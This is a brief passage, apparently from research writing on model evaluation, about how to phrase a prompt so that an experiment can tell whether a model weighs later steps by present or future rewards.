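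To find out whether a model judges later steps by its present rewards or its future ones, an experimenter would have to describe the rewards in the prompt without saying how to add them up. An instruction to maximize total points tells the model to use real-time-reward evaluation, so abandoning the best plan would be a failure to follow the instruction.
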